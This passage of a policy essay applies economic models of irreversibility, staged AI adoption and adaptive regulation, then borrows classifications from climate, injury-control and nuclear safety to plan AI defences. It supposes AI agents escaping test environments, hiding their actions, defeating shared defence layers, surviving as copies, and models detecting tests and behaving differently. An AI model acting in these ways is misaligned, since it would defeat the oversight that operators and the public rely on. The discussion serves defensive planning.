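The argument for waiting is clearest when a choice is all or nothing, as the decision to publish weights nearly is. Many other decisions are about how much to do, such as how fast to train new models or how much to spend on defences. The prospect of learning more can also be a reason to keep more flexibility in these decisions, which economists call the irreversibility effect. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein identified a condition that guarantees this effect, but it can fail when that condition isn't met.

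Suppose a hospital expects an attack next year on either its computers or its power supply, and defending against each attack costs 5. If the hospital will not learn in time which attack is coming, it has to set aside 10 now. If it will learn in time, it needs to set aside only 5 and can spend the other 5 on patients this year. That spending cannot be reversed, so the prospect of learning has led the hospital to take more irreversible action now.

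*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. The hospital is an extreme case, because no amount of extra care this year would make up for being defenceless next year. The paper also finds that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as people have more flexibility. The developer meets this condition, because learning the truth is worth nothing after an irreversible release, but the hospital does not, because it needs the information most when it has saved only 5.

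The hospital can save less only if it can buy the defence quickly once it knows which one it needs. If both defences took a year to install, it would have to order both now, however good its later information would be. Likewise, governments that expect better tests of AI systems next year could reasonably put off only the measures they can put in place quickly.

### When better information could cause a collapse

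Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, makes a more surprising claim: if failure is permanent, more precise information can make it more likely. The paper, a single-author preprint from January 2026, is about economic and political collapse rather than AI. Its argument relies on several assumptions:

- Failure is permanent, and nobody gains anything afterwards.
- People share a belief about how safe the situation is. If the belief gets bad enough, they switch abruptly to an action that can cause the failure.
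- Everyone relies on the same public source of information, and nobody can secretly get a better one.
- People decide how precise this source will be before they know what it will show. They can blur the information but not falsify it.

In Kirk's main example, two investors each decide whether to stay or withdraw, and the business collapses if either withdraws. Both stay if they learn nothing new, but bad news in a detailed report may lead one to withdraw. Kirk concludes that they should choose vaguer reports in advance.

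Better information about AI could make war more likely. Suppose a country will bomb a hostile rival's data centres if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the rival is about to build a system that could dominate the world. It currently puts the chance at 30%, so it does not attack. If inspectors then publish the exact truth, the risk of war rises from zero to 30%, because there is a 30% chance that they will confirm the country's fear.

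But suppose the country had started out 60% sure that there was something to fear. It would certainly attack without the inspectors, but sending them would lower the risk of war to 60%, because there is a 40% chance that they find nothing to fear. In this example, information raises the risk of war only if the country would not otherwise attack, so permanent failure does not make information harmful in general.

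Kirk's mathematics does not establish the broader claim either. Information would reduce the chance of survival if that chance rose steeply with people's confidence and then levelled off, but the conditions in the proof describe a curve that gets steeper at the threshold. In the investors' example, the chance that a misleading report causes a withdrawal from a profitable business should fall to 0 as reports become exact, but the paper gives it as 1.

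Kirk's other example is a colonial power that chooses both how much to take from a colony and how closely to monitor the risk of revolt. It is less convincing because there is only one decision-maker, who could ignore a detailed report if it didn't help. The danger is more plausible when information reaches several parties who may react to one another.

The assumption about public information is also hard to apply to AI. Governments spy on each other and employees leak, so keeping inspections vague might leave one side well informed and the other guessing. Secrecy would also deprive defenders of the warning they need. It would usually be safer to change how countries respond to bad news. If the two countries had agreed to hold emergency talks before any attack, the inspectors could publish the truth with much less risk.

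### When the remedy does lasting harm

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves cause harm. Climate scientists already include it in their risk assessments. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a war that stopped the spraying could cause rapid and catastrophic warming.

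Cremer and Kemp worry most about political responses. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority, and temporary measures become permanent. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpin much of the country's surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to build an unprecedented system of military secrecy and to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders who believed that AI threatened human extinction could use that threat to justify almost any measure.

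Emergency powers may not work. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives had more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This weakens the assumption that giving up some freedom makes a country safer. It does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since governments with wide emergency powers may differ in other ways, such as how well they prepare.

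They mainly criticise Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against technologies that could devastate civilisation. They argue that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create such dangers often control the surveillance too. They would rather stop dangerous technologies from being built, and cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research.

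This alternative has a response risk too. Weather modification was never as profitable as AI, and a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI would probably need much more monitoring than that treaty. Cremer and Kemp would put proposals to citizens' assemblies and wait for broader public approval, arguing that people who bear a risk are less likely to accept extreme measures. Assemblies are slow, so they would have to meet well before an emergency. The assemblies could also require every emergency power to expire unless a legislature renews it, which should lower the chance that it becomes permanent.

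Cremer and Kemp also distrust calculations that multiply uncertain probabilities by large losses, because the results look more scientific than they are. This objection applies to the 30% chance of harm in the developer's example. A partial answer is to check how wrong the estimate could be before the decision changed. If a harmful release causes a loss of 20, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 9%. If the developer can reverse the release and limit the total loss to 3, publishing now is better whenever the chance is below 40%. Two people who put the chance of harm at 10% and 35% would therefore make the same choice in each case, so they would do better to find out whether the release can be reversed than to argue about the probability.

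## Adopting AI when mistakes may be permanent

Knowing that a mistake can be reversed helps only if people will discover it. Tests might reveal a danger before anyone relies on an AI system, or the danger might appear only after thousands of schools and hospitals have started using the system. Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about delay, largely because they make opposite assumptions about when dangers are discovered.

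### When time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to AI. AI improves faster than the old technology, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that switched to AI can go back, but others cannot. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

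Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is evidence that one is less likely. The strength of this evidence doesn't depend on how many sectors use AI, so a sector learns as much by waiting as by switching.

A sector should switch if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Qₒ, Qₙ | Quality of the old technology and of AI | 1 and 1.2 |
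| gₒ, gₙ | Yearly growth in each quality | 1% and 3% |
| α | How well AI suits the sector | 1 |
| D | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of AI quality | 1.5 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which people discount the future | 5% |
| μ | Chance that a disaster is coming | 10% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | To be found |

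The left side is the sector's gain this year from switching, 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. On the right, μλ is the 0.5% chance that a disaster strikes this year, and multiplying by η gives the chance that it also leaves the sector stuck.

The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on. It can no longer produce its old output, which is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25 today. It also has to live with AI that produces 1.2 a year but does 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 of damage. That net loss of 0.6 grows as AI improves, so it is worth 0.6/(0.05 − 0.03) = 30. The condition becomes

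0.2 > 0.005 × η × 55

and the sector should switch only if η is below 0.73.

This limit is fairly permissive because a disaster is unlikely in any one year. A sector with a 90% chance of getting stuck should wait about a year and a half, then switch if there has been no disaster. By then, μ will have fallen and AI's lead over the old technology will have grown.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

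If AI improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, the case for switching weakens. The net damage to a stuck sector is worth 0.6/0.01 = 60 instead of 30, the total loss rises from 55 to 85, and the limit on η falls to 0.47. The sector with a 90% chance of getting stuck should then wait nearly four years.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so when AI improves faster, the potential damage grows faster too. And when AI is improving quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so society loses relatively little by missing the first few years.

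They also give an example for a whole economy. The chance of a disaster starts at 20%, half of the sectors that have adopted AI would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if AI grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The delays are partly due to how slowly people learn in the example. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so 20 uneventful years reduce its probability only from 20% to about 8%. If good evidence arrived within months, the delays would be much shorter.

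Faster progress becomes a reason to switch to AI sooner, rather than wait, when damages are small enough that a sector that cannot switch back would still produce more with AI than it lost. However, even a small chance of very large damage calls for a longer delay when adoption may be permanent.

Companies will usually switch too early because other people bear some of the damage. In the example, a company that bore damage of 1 instead of 1.5 would switch even if it were certain to get stuck, since 0.2 is greater than 0.005 × 25 = 0.125. A tax could correct this. For a sector with a 90% chance of getting stuck, it would start at 0.135 a year, or about two thirds of what the company gains by switching.

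A single tax for every sector can't change the order in which sectors switch, though. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may switch freely and the others have to wait until a set date. To decide which sectors must wait, regulators need some idea of where AI could do the most harm, but not exactly how much.

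### When only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans thinks that time alone may teach people very little about AI's harms. His 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only by using AI.

His model has two periods. In the first, a share x of the economy adopts AI. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but with probability μ AI is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, people notice by the end of the first period with probability x, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it. The discount factor δ is the weight people give to the second period.

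Let b be 1, d be 4 and δ be 0.9. Without any learning, AI would be worth adopting if the chance of harm were below 25%.

First suppose that people can withdraw AI completely. If everyone adopts it, they know by the end of the first period whether it is harmful. They then either withdraw it and get nothing, or keep it and get b. The expected value is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

which is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 39%

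Gans shows that when mistakes may be permanent, it is always best to adopt AI either everywhere or nowhere. At a 35% chance of harm, people should adopt it even though they can expect a loss in the first period, because they need to find out whether it is safe and waiting would only delay that.

If adoption is permanent, whoever adopts in the first period is stuck. The others can still stay out if harm appears, and join if it does not. The value of starting with a share x is then

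(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what people would expect if x of them adopted now and everyone adopted later, whatever they learned. The second part is what learning adds. People notice the harm with probability μx, which saves the remaining 1 − x from it. This part is zero if nobody adopts, because there is nothing to learn from, and also if everybody does, because there is nobody left to save. The best share in between is

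x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

Full adoption is now best only if the chance of harm is at most 15%. At 25%, b − μd is zero and half the economy should adopt. Above about 29%, nobody should adopt, because the value of the knowledge gained no longer outweighs the harm.

These results follow from the payoffs in the January 2024 draft, but some of the draft's printed formulas are inconsistent with them. It gives the denominator of the reversible limit as d − δb, which would allow adoption up to a 61% chance of harm, although its proof leads to d + δb. Its formula for the best share is also slightly wrong, and its cutoff for permanent adoption works out at 33% instead of 29%. These errors don't change the argument, and the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), has the same conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

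In the alternative, which Gans calls "lab learning", researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period under each kind of learning. Both cases use the same numbers, with the assumption that laboratory tests would detect half of all harmful systems before the second period.

| Chance of harm | Only use reveals it; reversible | Only use reveals it; permanent | Tests reveal it; reversible | Tests reveal it; permanent |
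|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | 69% | All | None |
| 27% | All | 45% | None | None |
| 35% | All | None | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

When adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 20%, people who can rely on tests should wait, while people who can't should let more than two thirds of the economy adopt AI. Both groups are equally afraid of AI and are trying to learn before they commit themselves. They would disagree only about where the value of learning first (the quasi-option value) comes from.

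The limits are less reliable than the comparison because they are calculated over only two periods, which leaves people little time to enjoy a technology that proves safe. If the benefits of safe AI lasted forever, the limit for reversible adoption would rise from 39% to 77%.

### Which assumption fits AI

According to Gans, lab learning works well when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the laboratory. This is why governments can require tests of medicines and building materials before anyone sells them. Lab learning works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A test might show that AI makes it harder to set fair homework, which could discourage students, but miss the benefit of giving each student a personal tutor for years. A test could also pass a social media algorithm that seems harmless for a month but changes people's behaviour later.

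Some catastrophic dangers, such as a model's ability to help novices make a pathogen, are easier to test for than these everyday ones. Others are harder to test for, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. Tests can also harm outsiders, as when one led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Gans's argument also depends on the first failure being survivable. The damage of 4 in the example is only a few times the benefit. With damage of 1,000, reversible adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were at most 0.19%, compared with 0.1% if people could learn nothing. Because learning less than doubles the acceptable risk, the case for finding out by trying is weak for harm on that scale, even if people could withdraw the technology afterwards.

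Acemoglu and Lensman's model is also poorly suited to the worst outcomes, because it treats damage as lost output, and no amount of extra production in other sectors would make up for extinction. They acknowledge that this treatment may not be appropriate for existential risk.

Successful withdrawal depends partly on organisations keeping staff who can do the work without AI. Gans adds that by the time harm appears, developers may have taken one design so far that no workable alternative exists. His example is nuclear power, where military priorities influenced the choice of reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did. Governments could pay for research on several kinds of AI to keep alternatives available.

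These are rough judgments for four uses of AI:

| Use | Would tests reveal the danger? | Is the first failure survivable? | Does withdrawal work? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a shop's customers | Partly | Yes | Yes, within a day | Adopt and watch for problems |
| Tutoring in schools | Poorly; some effects take years | Yes | With difficulty | Begin with some schools |
| Running power grids | Partly | Perhaps not, if many fail together | Only while people can still run them | Begin with small, separate grids and keep the staff |
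| A published model that may help people make pathogens | Partly | Perhaps not | No | Finish testing before publication |

Neither model provides a good way to manage the hardest case, a danger that people can discover only by using AI and might not survive. Using AI on a small scale helps if the damage is proportional to the number of users, which is an assumption of both models. People could survive a failure in one small power grid, for example. But a single terrorist with access to the pathogen AI could do almost as much harm as a thousand, so a small release would carry most of the danger and people would learn little from it.

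Preparation helps under both assumptions. If better defences cut the damage in Gans's example from 4 to 2, the limit for full, permanent adoption would rise from 15% to 34%. Gans also points out that investing in defences reduces the need to learn by using AI, because there is less harm for that knowledge to prevent.

### Trying AI on a small scale first

In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how a regulator could organise such experiments. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release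 the system widely or must withdraw it.

The best size for a test depends on what people could learn from it. Suppose a test on the whole population would certainly produce useful information, and a test needs four times as many users to double its chance of doing so. If the information is worth 40% of the expected cost of exposing everybody, the best test covers (0.4/2)² = 4% of the population and has a 20% chance of producing useful information. A developer that ignored most of the harm to other people might think the information was worth as much as the expected cost of exposing everybody, and would then test on 25% of the population.

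Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a compulsory test to making developers pay for the harm they cause. A tax on actual harm would work if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. The regulator could instead set the tax in advance and adjust it to each developer's beliefs, but only the developer knows those beliefs, and it could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. A compulsory test doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes.

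The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave a restricted group access to the Claude Mythos model, as a real example of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks. It reports that people at early presentations of the paper often thought it implausible that a company would do this. But Glasswing is one company's choice about one model, and it doesn't show that companies would run tests as cautious as a regulator would want.

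The proposed procedure depends on the regulator being able to reverse the first release, which is realistic for an online service but not for published weights. A short test may also miss problems that appear only in the long run.

For a company deciding whether to adopt AI, a pilot is worthwhile only if it teaches something that will still be useful later. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares installing AI throughout a company now, running a limited pilot, and waiting. He assumes models will keep improving but a system installed today will benefit from only some of the improvement. In one of his examples, models become 80% better on average and today's system can use a fifth of the gain. Installing it now is worth −0.098, compared with 0.014 for waiting and 0.117 for a pilot. If the company built the system so that it could use four fifths of the gain, installing it now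 would be worth 0.358, making it the best choice.

The pilot costs 0.12 in this example, and it would still be better than waiting at any cost up to about 0.22, because it teaches the company how to prepare its data, check the results and train its staff, which will be useful with later models. If it produced only an impressive demonstration, waiting would be better. Tewari also wants companies to decide in advance which results would lead them to go ahead or stop, since otherwise a pilot can go on indefinitely.

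Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Tewari finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay full adoption, but in his model this is because today's system will become outdated. The irreversible loss is the money a company spends on installation. The model includes no harm to anyone else, so his results have little bearing on catastrophes. He works for a firm that invests in AI companies, and he describes his numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

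### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A pilot followed by full release has only two steps, and regulators may want many more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by time with learning by use and propose an "adaptive speed limit". At each date, regulators cap how far a company may develop or deploy a technology, and the company is free to choose any level up to the cap. As evidence comes in, regulators raise the cap quickly, slowly or not at all. They never lower it, because every expansion in the model is irreversible.

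Regulators set the cap at the level of adoption they would choose if they controlled the technology themselves and had only their own information. As a rough illustration, Gans gives an example in which adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 25%. The cap would start at half the economy, then rise to the whole economy if no harm appeared or stay at half if it did.

The company probably knows more about its technology than the regulators do, and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit nevertheless gives the best guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it discounts the harm (within the broad class of preferences they consider). The idea behind the proof is fairly simple:

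1. If the company has no extra information and goes right up to the cap, it does what the regulators would have done.
2. If it stops below the cap, it must have a reason to be cautious, such as worrying test results or the chance of learning more by waiting.
3. Society has more to lose from a harmful technology than the company does, so a reason that is good enough for the company is good enough for society.

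Regulators can therefore benefit from the company's caution without finding out what it knows. But they do have to know how much harm the technology could do if it proves dangerous, which is hard to estimate for AI. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, so the speed limit may not be best on average.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove, for technologies that expand in a finite number of steps, that no other policy with this guarantee is "time-consistent". A policy is time-consistent if regulators will not later find a rule that is clearly better for the rest of the period. This matters because a company that expects regulators to change their minds might, for example, hold back for a while to get a more generous rule. The proof assumes that regulators want what is best for society. Regulators who feared blame for an accident might refuse to raise the cap after good news, and regulators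 under pressure from a company might raise it too soon.

The two ways of learning may also depend on each other. A side effect may become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither a large, short trial nor a small, long one would reveal it. This is a reason to raise the cap in stages and wait between them. Slower growth also gives safety researchers and lawmakers time to make the technology less harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy when the harm can be reduced over time, even if it is harder to fix once the technology is widespread.

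They leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce it. In hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature to them, because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but regulators with an adaptive limit would have had to decide how much it should slow the next increase.

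## Which classifications from other hazards fit AI

Regulators responding to an AI incident have few earlier ones to learn from. AI planners could borrow ways of classifying safety measures from engineers, doctors and emergency planners, who have dealt with other dangers for decades. But each classification suits the danger it was designed for, and AI may differ from that danger in important ways.

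### Five tests for a borrowed classification

Five questions help to decide whether a classification will still work for AI:

1. Does the hazard react to the defence? Floodwater doesn't study a wall to find its weak point, but a burglar might.
2. Do the layers of defence fail independently? If each of three layers fails one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they share a cause, it could be one time in ten.
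3. Is there warning time? A response plan is worthless if the harm is complete before anyone notices.
4. Can society survive a failure and learn from it? Many safety rules exist because investigators studied an accident.
5. Does the source persist after the event? The energy of a car crash is gone in an instant, but a virus can go on to infect someone else.

The answers for AI depend on the kind of failure.

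| Test | Malfunction | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it react? | No | Yes, because the people behind it do | Yes, if the system works against its operators |
| Do layers fail independently? | Not if they share a model or a mistaken assumption | Partly, since attackers look for a way around all of them | Often not, since the same abilities may defeat several |
| Is there warning? | Sometimes, from smaller faults | Often some months | Perhaps none, if the system hides what it is doing |
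| Can society survive and learn? | Usually | Usually, but perhaps not after an engineered pandemic | Perhaps not |
| Does the source persist? | Until engineers fix it | Yes, once the weights are public | Yes, if any copy survives |

A classification that works well for malfunctions may not work for loss of control, which is the failure people have the least experience with.

### Climate policy

Climate policy began with mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation, which means coping with the warming that happens anyway. (People who write about AI use "mitigation" more broadly, for almost any safety measure.) Geoengineering adds two more responses, which the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009) treats separately. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Solar geoengineering reflects a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying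 sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere.

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, rated each method on four criteria, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). These are four of its ratings:

| Method | Effectiveness | Affordability | Timeliness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in the upper atmosphere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 5 |
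| Planting forests | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Reflectors in space | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

No method does well on every criterion. Particles would start to cool the planet within a year or two of deployment but might have serious side effects, whereas carbon removal would take decades to make a noticeable difference. The Royal Society declined to combine the scores and choose a best method, because people first have to decide how much safety they would give up for speed or a lower price. Emergency measures against AI involve a similar trade-off between speed and safety, so AI planners should be equally reluctant to combine scores.

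However, the Royal Society's timeliness criterion combines how ready a method is with how quickly it would work, and AI options should have a separate score for each. Disconnecting a country's networks might take years to prepare but only minutes once someone gave the order, and an average score would hide the long preparation time.

The Royal Society also calls reversibility very important, but leaves it out of the ratings because all the methods are probably technically reversible within a decade or two, so it would not help anyone choose among them. For AI it is one of the most useful criteria, because a company can shut down an online service in a day but can never recall published weights. This difference matches the report's distinction between "encapsulated" methods, such as an air-capture plant that stays in one place and that its owner can switch off, and methods that release material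 into the wider environment, such as spraying particles. Hosting a model is encapsulated in this sense, while publishing its weights is a release.

People may not switch a technology off even when they can. The Royal Society warns that investors in air capture might resist closing their plants, and lists signs that a technology will be hard to abandon: long lead times, high capital costs, large production units, major infrastructure, resistance to criticism, and hype. AI data centre construction shows most of these signs.

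### Sudden warming and its equivalent in AI

The best-known danger of solar geoengineering is the rapid warming that could follow if it stopped. Reflecting sunlight doesn't stop greenhouse gases from accumulating. Suppose these gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C a decade, and governments offset this for 50 years by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere. If they then stopped spraying and most of the offset 1°C appeared within ten years, the planet would warm several times as fast as it would have without spraying.

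A similar thing could happen with AI monitoring. Suppose a company's agents would cause one serious incident a year without a monitor, and that this number doubles every year as the agents become more capable. If the monitor stops 99% of incidents, the company can expect 0.32 a year after five years, so its agents look safer than they were at the start. If the monitor then failed, the company could expect 32 a year. A similar jump can follow a pause in training.

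The Royal Society's advice would allow solar geoengineering only for a limited time, and only alongside large emission cuts or carbon removal, so that people could eventually stop using it. A company that relies on a monitor for its AI agents should likewise be working on agents that don't need one.

Carbon removal is a misleading comparison because it suggests that people can release something now and clean it up later. Removing half of the excess carbon dioxide would undo a large part of the warming, but deleting half the copies of a dangerous model would achieve almost nothing, because anyone could copy one of the rest. The closest equivalent is repairing the software flaws the model could exploit, which leaves the model in circulation but gives it less to attack.

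Climate policy also had decades of warning, and the climate does not resist attempts to cool it. Planners who use its four responses as a model for AI may therefore expect more time and less resistance than they will get.

### Injury control

Campaigns against road deaths traditionally tried to make people behave more carefully, often without success. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, argued that there are many ways to reduce injuries even when nobody can prevent the accident. They divided an injury into a pre-event phase, when brakes and sober drivers help, an event phase, when seat belts and guardrails help, and a post-event phase, when ambulances and rehabilitation help.

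William Haddon, a doctor who led an American road-safety institute, combined these phases with the factors that contribute to an injury. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* describes the current version of his matrix, which has four columns: the host (whoever is hurt), the agent or its carrier, the physical environment, and the social environment. Public health planners have used it outside road safety. For example, *The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness and Response* applies it to a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

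Anyone filling in the matrix has to decide when the event starts and ends. *Estimation of radiation-induced health hazards from a “dirty bomb” attack with radiocesium* starts it at the explosion and ends it when victims reach medical care. It also puts each measure in the phase in which it takes effect, regardless of when people prepared it.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and shuts off a region's electricity. The event begins when the agent escapes and ends when engineers regain control of the grid.

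| | People who need electricity | AI agent | Computers and grid | Companies and authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Almost nothing they can do | Train it to stay within its instructions | Give the test computers no physical connection to the internet | Let someone outside the team veto the test |
| Event | Hospitals switch to generators and stored medicine | Send a stop command; let its permissions expire | Separate parts of the grid with hand-operated switches | The company warns the grid operator at once |
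| Post-event | Treat the injured; deliver food and water | Search for surviving copies | Replace damaged controls and restart | Investigate independently and change the rules |

The first cell is nearly empty, which is unusual. *A life course approach to injury prevention* lists the driver's skill, experience and speed in the same cell of its matrix for car crashes. Drivers can do a lot to avoid their own injuries, but a patient on a ventilator has no influence over an AI company's tests. This lack of influence strengthens the case for involving the public in decisions about such tests.

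The matrix needs three changes to suit AI. First, each cell needs a starting date, because the matrix shows when a measure takes effect but not how far in advance work on it must start.

Second, planners should mark every cell that the agent could reach. Ice on a road cannot disable an airbag, but an escaped agent might block the stop command, cut off the telephones or sabotage an internet-connected generator. Hand-operated switches and stored medicine would probably still work.

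Third, an AI failure may not end with the post-event phase. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* reports that the forces in even a low-speed crash typically cause injuries within a tenth of a second, after which the energy is spent. But if a copy of the AI agent survives, the region may be back in the pre-event phase without anyone there knowing it.

### Haddon's ten countermeasures

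In a 1973 paper, Haddon listed ten countermeasures, ordered by stage from the creation of the energy that causes an injury to the repair of the damage. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) reprints his description of the fifth, which he illustrates with the evacuation of the Bikini islanders. The AI examples in the table are new, while most of the injury examples come from Baker and Haddon.

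| Countermeasure | Injury example | AI example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | Not making gunpowder | Not training the model | Preventing |
| 2. Create less of it | Cars with a lower top speed | Training a model with narrower abilities | Preventing |
| 3. Keep it from getting out | Safety catches on guns | Guarding the weights | Preventing |
| 4. Slow its release | Cloth that burns slowly | Releasing a model in stages | Delaying |
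| 5. Separate it from people in space or time | Power lines out of reach | Keeping power-station controls off the internet | Adjusting |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | Barriers beside roads | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Adjusting |
| 7. Make contact less damaging | Padded dashboards | Databases that keep old versions, so people can undo an agent's changes | Adjusting |
| 8. Strengthen whatever it hits | Treating brittle bones | Repairing flaws in software | Adjusting |
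| 9. Detect and limit the damage quickly | Ambulances | Revoking an agent's access | Adjusting |
| 10. Repair the damage | Rehabilitation | Restoring records and services | Adjusting |

The list is a good checklist, especially for AI companies, whose safety plans concentrate on testing. Six of the ten countermeasures are ways of adjusting. The seventh countermeasure deserves more attention than it gets, because it makes harm easier to reverse without requiring anyone to predict what an agent will do. The list has no obvious category for measures that replace one danger with another.

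Haddon's classification works less well as a theory, because it depends on identifying the agent of an injury, without which the injury cannot occur. For most injuries the agent is energy, which engineers can measure. By studying people who survived falls of up to 150 feet, the engineer Hugh De Haven showed how much force a body can withstand. His work implied that most people killed in car crashes would have survived in cars that protected them properly. AI has no comparable quantity. Computing power is the closest, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it, so nobody can name an amount below which a model is harmless.

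### Protection that does not depend on being careful

Two of Baker and Haddon's rules apply to AI unchanged. One is to prefer "passive" protection, which works without anyone's cooperation. Purifying the public water supply is passive, while telling people to boil their water is active. In one American community, researchers showed professionally made seat-belt advertisements to viewers on one of two television cables, and belt use did not increase. Even in cars that would not start until belts were fastened, only about half of drivers wore them in early results, compared with a quarter in other cars.

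Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions is active protection because it depends on that person's attention. Someone who has approved 500 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it, and may look for a way to switch off the requests. A test computer without a network connection is passive protection, which works even when everyone is tired.

The other rule is to choose measures by how much harm they prevent, even if they don't address the main cause. Guardrails protect drivers who are drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, as well as those whose brakes have failed. Hospital generators help whether a blackout is caused by a rogue AI agent, a terrorist or a storm, so buying them makes sense even for people who disagree about AI.

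Injury researchers also had plenty of data. By 1974, 119 American emergency rooms listed product-related injuries every evening, and a central agency collected the lists the same night. The US government, by contrast, learned of the Medicare portal incident only after 84 days.

### Five levels of nuclear defence

Nuclear engineers arrange safeguards in five levels, each a backup in case the previous one fails. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described these levels in 1996.

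| Level | In a nuclear power station | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent faults | Cautious design and careful construction | Training and testing |
| 2. Detect and correct faults | Control and monitoring systems | Monitoring the agent's actions |
| 3. Control expected accidents | Emergency cooling | Isolating the agent automatically |
| 4. Control worse accidents | Protecting the containment building | Disconnecting data centres or networks |
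| 5. Limit the harm outside | Evacuation and iodine tablets | Backup power, food and medicine |

The levels are a useful reminder that a company's own safeguards are not enough. An AI company can provide the first three, but only governments, hospitals and utilities can provide the fifth. They have to be ready even if the company is confident that the fifth level will never be needed.

The boundary between the third and fourth levels is harder to transfer to AI. Before building a nuclear power station, engineers list the accidents it must withstand. They can do this because a reactor has one purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will use it for, so its list would be out of date almost immediately.

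The levels are also less independent than they look, even in nuclear power. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power station's external electricity supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. The same disaster damaged roads and communications that the emergency services needed outside the station. This damage was accidental, but an AI system working against its operators might deliberately look for weaknesses that the five levels share.

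A reactor also produces steadily less heat after operators shut it down, so it becomes easier to keep cool. An escaped AI system may instead become harder to contain over time, because it can keep finding more computers to run on.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Another comparison with nuclear technology concerns who may have access to the technology. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a guide for an international AI institution, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on a similar scale. Researchers have also looked to the IAEA and to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative.

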